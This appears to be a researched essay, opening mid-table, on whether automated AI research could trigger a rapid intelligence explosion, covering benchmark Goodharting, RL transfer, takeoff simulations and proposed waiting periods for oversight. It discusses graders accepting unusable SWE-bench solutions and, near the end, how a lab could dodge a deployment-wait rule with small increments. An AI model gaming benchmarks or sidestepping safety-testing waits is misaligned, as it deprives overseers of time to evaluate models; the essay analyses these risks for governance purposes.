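| 10 | 4.00 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

After ten doublings, software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start and is improving four times as fast. Broad capability has risen only about 16-fold, and its growth rate has more than halved. With these values of λ and β, growth in broad capability slows if the passthrough falls by more than about 13 per cent per doubling.

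The passthrough could fall if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them at other work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

They also admit that their division is too clean. A narrow acceleration would probably include other work that is easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. It could also become broad if, for example, a system that was only trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to make models learn from very few examples while in use.

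Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about the same amount for each doubling of training compute over many orders of magnitude, so each doubling of efficiency also seems to raise capability on the index by a roughly constant amount. But this is weak evidence about work that benchmarks measure badly.

### The Goodhart singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this to a lab whose AI researchers work apart from the rest of the economy. They would use the lab's own tests to improve their models, which would appear to approach superintelligence without becoming much better at real work.

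Reed thinks AI systems mostly become good at what they get to practise. Programming is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has plenty of description and advice but no step-by-step record of people doing the work. He compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Even a model that learned a thousand times more efficiently couldn't learn from records that were never made.

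A lab could simulate the missing practice, but it would have to know whether success in the simulation would carry over to the real world. For example, it could write a test of restaurant management, but only an actual restaurant would show whether customers came. Reed also suspects that some information cannot be simulated because it arises only when people make choices in a market, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

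Tests can mislead even in programming. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If half of the accepted solutions were always unusable, a model's real performance would be half its score but could still accelerate as fast as the score. The passthrough falls only if the unusable share grows as the lab trains harder. That could easily happen with a fixed set of tests, though the lab could also keep writing new tests and correcting the graders.

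### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert reached a similar view from training models. In his 2025 essay for Interconnects, he wrote that labs treat popular benchmarks as training goals and buy data that looks almost identical to the test questions. A steep rise in a benchmark score is then much weaker evidence of general improvement than a similar rise on an unseen test. He also contrasted AI research with the board game Go. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by training in a closed world with simple rules, whereas much of AI research is open-ended and has no simple way to check success.

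Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which he published in March 2026, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. Lambert expects friction to use up much of the benefit, so that progress looks closer to a straight line than an exponential. He describes three sources of friction:

- **Narrow goals.** AI systems are good at improving one number, such as a model's prediction error, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things.
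- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to try similar solutions.
- **Resources and politics.** People decide which projects get compute, and they are unlikely to give AI systems sole control of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The limits on agents and resources would slow any kind of research. If AI research pursues narrow goals, it could also advance without making AI better at everything else, because people do not always find a model with a lower prediction error more useful.

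Lambert repeated these points in September 2026 in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement). He expected AI to make the cycle of designing and running experiments ten times faster in the near future, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. He would expect something less predictable if there were fundamental breakthroughs that took imagination.

In March he had written that language models would not take jobs from top AI researchers any time soon, but by October he expected more of AI research to be automatable. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he found it reasonable to predict that within two to three years AI would automate pretraining research, or at least the choice of architecture and data for the current kind of model. He also expected AI agents to bring the software that runs models close to the limits of the chips,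 because speed and cost are easy to measure.

Lambert still doesn't expect this to make models very different in nature or to bring general superintelligence. His forecast is close to the narrow case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but it does not predict a software-only explosion, because he attributes much of the coming progress to running current tools with more inference compute. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could not keep adding that compute.

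### How far do gains from RL transfer?

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL on one or two checkable subjects did not make models better at everything, which suggests that the distinction between narrow and broad capability matters. The researchers trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's training, its coding improved, but it still did not improve at everything.

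Their explanation is that RL makes a model favour the approaches that succeeded in training. On one programming question, the original Qwen3 used three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. Over 240 questions, the average number of approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training therefore improves performance on a new task if the task needs one of the favoured approaches, and worsens it if the task needs an approach that training has made rare.

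Some skills transfer. In the experiments described earlier, practice on small programming puzzles improved maths, and practice in artificial desktop applications improved the use of real ones. But in both cases the tasks were similar and had checkable results. The models were also fairly small, and Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps. Frontier labs train on far more varied tasks, which might make the gains more general.

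AI labs buy environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which is some evidence that they don't expect models to learn such skills on the job soon. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points to the companies that build these environments and argues that the training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. But a lab might still pay for it to have a more useful product to sell in the meantime.

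### Mathematics and open-ended work

Goodhart's law barely applies to mathematics, because a correct proof is the goal, not a proxy for it. Cunningham and colleagues think that in a narrow acceleration, AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

Lambert thinks progress is already uneven in this way. In his September post, he agreed with much of a discussion between three AI researchers. By his summary, current techniques solve problems that people know how to state, but they don't generalise well to harder, unfamiliar problems in most fields where answers can only partly be checked. He calls progress in mathematics an exception. A falling passthrough would produce such a gap, but the gap could also widen while both kinds of work accelerated, if the verifiable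 kind accelerated more.

Economic data cannot yet distinguish these cases. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. AI may not have been good enough at most of the work, or firms may have been slow to adopt it.

AI research contains both kinds of work, so weakness at open-ended tasks could also limit the narrow loop. This problem came up in the episode of Patel's podcast that Lambert reviewed, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), one of the three researchers, Charlie O'Neill, separated research with a measurable goal from research where the goal still has to be found. His example of the second kind was the move from training AI on games,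 as DeepMind did, to Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train a model to predict text. Optimising game scores would never have led to that decision.

The panel left open the possibility of fast, broad progress. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI could surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. According to Lambert's summary, Beren Millidge guessed about five years for the areas labs focus on, and possibly longer for all fields. Neither forecast assumes a fixed stock of chips.

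### Could a lab find a better way to learn?

In his Forethought essay on data, Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer poorly, but argues that learning algorithms, the methods that train them, transfer very well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero method mastered both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people can learn physics.

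An automated lab would therefore not have to train its AI for every job in advance. It could look for a method that learns a new job from as little data as a person needs, and then apply that method outside. Davidson suggests four ways to get there:

- train models from scratch with less data;
- improve how they learn from material in the context window;
- generate synthetic data from a small amount of real data;
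- find an entirely new approach.

He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, because it is unclear how much language models have improved in this respect. He expects some combination of the four to succeed.

His machine examples support only part of this argument. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself to master each game, and Transformers for images train on enormous collections of pictures. The methods worked in new fields but did not learn quickly there. The human brain does learn new fields quickly, but evolution shaped it in the real world, not in a simulation.

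Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems. Davidson replies that a lab could develop a method on some digital tasks, such as maths and coding, and test it on very different ones, such as an online game, specialised accounting software or a government IT system. The lab would also test it on a few real-world tasks, and repeat the process until it found a method that transferred well. Davidson thinks companies are much better placed than evolution to find such a method, because evolution never selected for transfer to modern jobs.

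Goodhart's law applies again here, because repeated testing turns the tasks meant to measure transfer into targets too. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 equally good methods, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner will score about 16 points above its true level. The lab can correct this by testing the winner on new tasks, which AI could produce in large numbers.

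However, new digital tasks would not reveal every weakness in a learning method. A computer can usually reset these tasks, run them quickly and grade the results, but many jobs don't provide such feedback. A manager may wait a year to learn whether a new hire was a good choice, and will never know how the other candidate would have done. A learning method could pass every digital test and still depend on fast, clear feedback. An isolated lab might well find a much better way to learn digital work, but it could not confirm that the method worked for jobs like the manager's.

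Real labs are not isolated, and Reed accepts that they can learn from their own programming and from some of their marketing, communications and legal work. Davidson's plan also needs only a few real jobs as tests. Reed's objection is therefore strong against a lab that relies on simulations alone, but much weaker against one that checks its methods on a varied sample of real work. Those checks could still be slow, because if a job's results take a year to appear, testing a method on that job takes at least a year.

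The lab must also be able to find the method. Cunningham and colleagues worry that AI researchers could be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. If so, the narrow loop could run for some time without producing the method that Davidson's argument depends on. He replies that an explosion would compress many years of research into one, and that people prove that such efficient learning is possible.

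### Learning real jobs

Even AI that learns very well would need examples to learn from. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job within four months. AI would take longer to learn skills specific to one position, because it might have only one person to learn from.

Companies may not want to provide these recordings, since their data often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay them very well for the data, or train a model that only the company supplying it may use. The second arrangement would protect the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their data. Employees might also resist training their replacements. Davidson still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most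 work within a year of the explosion, because once one firm adopted it, the others would find it hard not to do the same.

Reed expects AI companies to gather this experience more slowly, through customers or by entering one industry after another themselves. They could build factories and hire people to wear cameras and motion sensors, but that would be expensive and would limit progress to the pace of ordinary business.

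Davidson's four-month figure covers only the time needed to collect recordings, which show how people do a job now. To do the job better than any of those people, AI might have to try new approaches and wait for the results, which can take years in medicine or management.

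## How fast and how far could an explosion go?

If r is above 1, automated research accelerates, but the result could be anything from a few months of rapid progress to a decade of progress in one year. The speed of the explosion depends heavily on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes over, and its size depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

### A simulation of the explosion

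Davidson and Houlden estimated both in their August 2025 simulation for Forethought. It begins when a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to test a model or assess legal risks. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Set the time the first doubling of software takes. Software had recently doubled every three months, so if automation makes progress 8 times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days.
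2. Double the software and add the time taken to the total.
3. Work out how long the next doubling will take.
4. Lower r a little, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

A doubling here means any improvement that is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. The third step uses this formula:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The median value of p, 0.3, reflects both duplicated work and a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

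Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the moment of automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden had several estimates of the initial speed-up. A survey of five AI researchers implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. A Cobb–Douglas calculation gave 15, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

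To get their median r of 1.2, they raised Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to about 4, then lowered it, partly because training runs could not grow and ideas would keep getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson made similar adjustments.

### How far software could improve

The distance to the limits of software progress is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden start by estimating that a human uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime. They assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 operations. If that AI is about as good as a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. They allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

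Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than human learning a method could be. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but, at one data point per second, takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule for language models, that is far too little data for its size, and fixing this alone could save a factor of 10 to 100,000. A learner could also study only relevant, well-explained material, and AI copies could share what they learn directly instead of through language. Multiplying all such gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the top of this range from 14 to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice, which makes the total distance 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

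Even the low end is a millionfold gain. By comparison, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. Ord adds that an explosion could stop well before software reaches its limits. For example, the best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm, or the available data may lack information that AI needs for some skills.

### What the simulation found

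Progress in the results is measured in years at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software.

| Progress | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress takes 24 doublings of software in this model. The next table shows roughly how long those doublings take from the day of automation, calculated from Davidson and Houlden's equations with the distance to the limits and p at their medians.

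| r at the start | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 29 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2.4 | 13 months | 3 months | Under a month |

The value of r makes the biggest difference. If r is 0.6, even a 32-fold initial speed-up is not enough to fit three years of progress into one. If r is 1.2, whether that happens depends on the size of the initial speed-up.

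In the median case, progress accelerates surprisingly little after the initial jump to 8 times its old pace. Because r falls from 1.2 towards zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two orders of magnitude. By then, progress has reached about 11 times its old pace, and it slows down from there.

Whether software could make ten years of progress in one year also depends on how far it is from its limits. In the simulation, each order of magnitude of improvement counts as a year of progress, and every distance from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is equally likely. In 40 per cent of the runs, software therefore reaches its limits before it has made ten years of progress, however fast it improves.

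### Can guessed inputs give useful answers?

A figure like 57 per cent looks much more precise than the guesses behind it. The highest guess for the initial speed-up is 16 times the lowest, and the highest guess for r is nine times the lowest. Davidson and Houlden raise the same objection under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They ask readers to trust at most one significant figure and provide an online version where people can enter their own inputs.

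They defend only the broad conclusion that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new approach to AI. They also tested a version in which automation arrives gradually. Because it starts earlier, r is higher and the limits are further away. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years in one rose from 18 to 32 per cent, so the conclusion about a threefold speed-up is more robust than the one about a tenfold speed-up.

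In another model, changing one guess moves the forecast by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, adapts a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by adding a separate input for how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement will be useful in practice. If this judgement improves slowly, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. If it improves as fast as AI's other research judgement, the date is June 2027.

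### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would be 10 times as fast after about a year and a half. Their estimate includes no jump on the day of automation, so software starts at its present pace and all the extra speed comes from feedback. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, by contrast, progress is already 8 times as fast on the first day and passes 10 times after about three months.

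The two models differ even more in what happens next. Chan and colleagues keep r constant, which implies a tenfold speed-up after 17 months and infinite efficiency less than two months later, though they accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

The peak speed of progress depends heavily on when r starts to fall. If r fell steadily from the beginning and reached zero after 11 orders of magnitude, progress in the model would peak at about five times its present pace. A tenfold speed-up without an initial jump therefore requires r to stay high for several more doublings, and nobody can check against historical data whether it would.

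### How long each cycle takes

Better software improves AI researchers only after the lab has built it into a model they can use. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. During that time, the researchers can collect ideas for the next model, but they do not get better.

Ord calls the time it takes to go round this loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds for a change to a scaffold to decades for a new way of making chips. He shows that capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely, because each loop probably has some minimum length. Once the loop reached that minimum, if each trip round it multiplied capability by the same amount, progress would be exponential. It might be very fast, but its growth rate would stay constant.

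The obvious way for a lab to shorten the loop is to keep the same base model and post-train it again every couple of weeks. Suppose retraining from scratch takes three months and doubles capability each time, while a two-week round of post-training adds 20 per cent. The last column shows what happens if each round of post-training adds a fifth less than the one before.

| Time | Retraining every three months | Post-training every two weeks, same gain each time | Post-training every two weeks, shrinking gains |
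|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 10.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 114 times | 2.6 times |

To keep up with retraining, each two-week round of post-training has to add only about 11 per cent, but every round has to add that much. If the gains shrink from round to round, post-training matches retraining for the first three months and then adds almost nothing.

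OpenAI's 18 months of progress on a single base model suggests that gains can continue for quite a long time. But OpenAI was also adding compute, and in the RL experiments described earlier, a given model approached a ceiling and better pretraining led to better results after RL. Ord likewise expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the rest of the system stays the same. A lab would probably do best to keep post-training its current model while a new base model trains, although the two would have to share chips.

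The lab could also shorten its training runs. Cutting a run from three months to two weeks uses up a 6.5-fold gain in training efficiency, or about 2.7 doublings. When Davidson and Houlden's simulation accounts for this, the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of software rather than five. The adjustment changes their probabilities by at most about two percentage points. But this version of the simulation lets training runs keep getting shorter, whereas Ord expects them to reach a minimum length.

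The wait for a new model matters much more late in an explosion than at the start. With Chan and colleagues' values, a lab that updates its AI researchers every two weeks reaches the tenfold speed-up after about 15.5 months, and one that updates them every three months reaches it after 18. Their own figure of 17 months assumes one update per doubling. Once it reaches the tenfold speed-up, the lab with three-month cycles would have to make software more than 100 times as efficient in a single cycle to stay on course, using AI researchers that do not improve until the cycle ends. If those researchers can't find that much to improve, the length of the cycle limits progress, however high r is.

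### If software alone is not enough

An r below 1 on fixed chips would rule out a software-only explosion in these models, but AI progress could still accelerate with help from the rest of the economy. AI could help design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. It could also earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips, data and research.

Gains from separate feedback loops add up, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. If each 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 per cent through automated software research, that loop alone would fade. But if better chips add another 0.15 per cent and investment adds 0.1, the total is 1.05 per cent, and progress accelerates. These numbers are made up, but a fairly weak loop can matter in this way when software alone is already close to the 1 per cent threshold.

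Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse these combined loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They find that growth becomes explosive if technological feedback between research sectors, together with economic feedback from higher output, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5 per cent makes growth infinite within six years.

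The infinite result is again a sign that the model no longer applies, but the six years suggest that this route could be much slower than software alone. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly suggests that the wider loops may take 5 to 20 years, compared with a few months for software.

The slower route would give governments more to measure and more time to act. Factories, power stations and chip purchases are hard to hide, whereas a lab can improve its software without outsiders noticing.

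### Why speed matters for oversight

Evaluators need time to find out whether a new model is safe, and faster research does not necessarily speed up their work. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a lab could make about 20 months' worth of progress in the 60 days that evaluators spent testing one model, so their report would cover a model far behind the lab's latest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Amodei describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

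Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once the loop takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

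The wait would slow the fastest loops most, because it effectively sets a minimum generation time. If a lab could not start work on a model until the previous model's wait had ended, a 60-day wait would cut the number of three-month cycles in a year from four to about 2.4, and the number of two-week cycles from 26 to about five.

In practice, research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock included this in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. On Gould and Bostock's figures, the proposed 60-day wait would gain about four months.

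Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects a long slowdown to require an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

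If a required delay before internal deployment covered only models much stronger than their immediate predecessor, a lab could avoid it by making a small improvement every two weeks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up and eventually trigger a new wait. The wait would begin when the lab registered a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. Until it ended, the lab could use that version only for safety testing, but could keep training the model. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many AI systems work together or when one works on a task for a long time.
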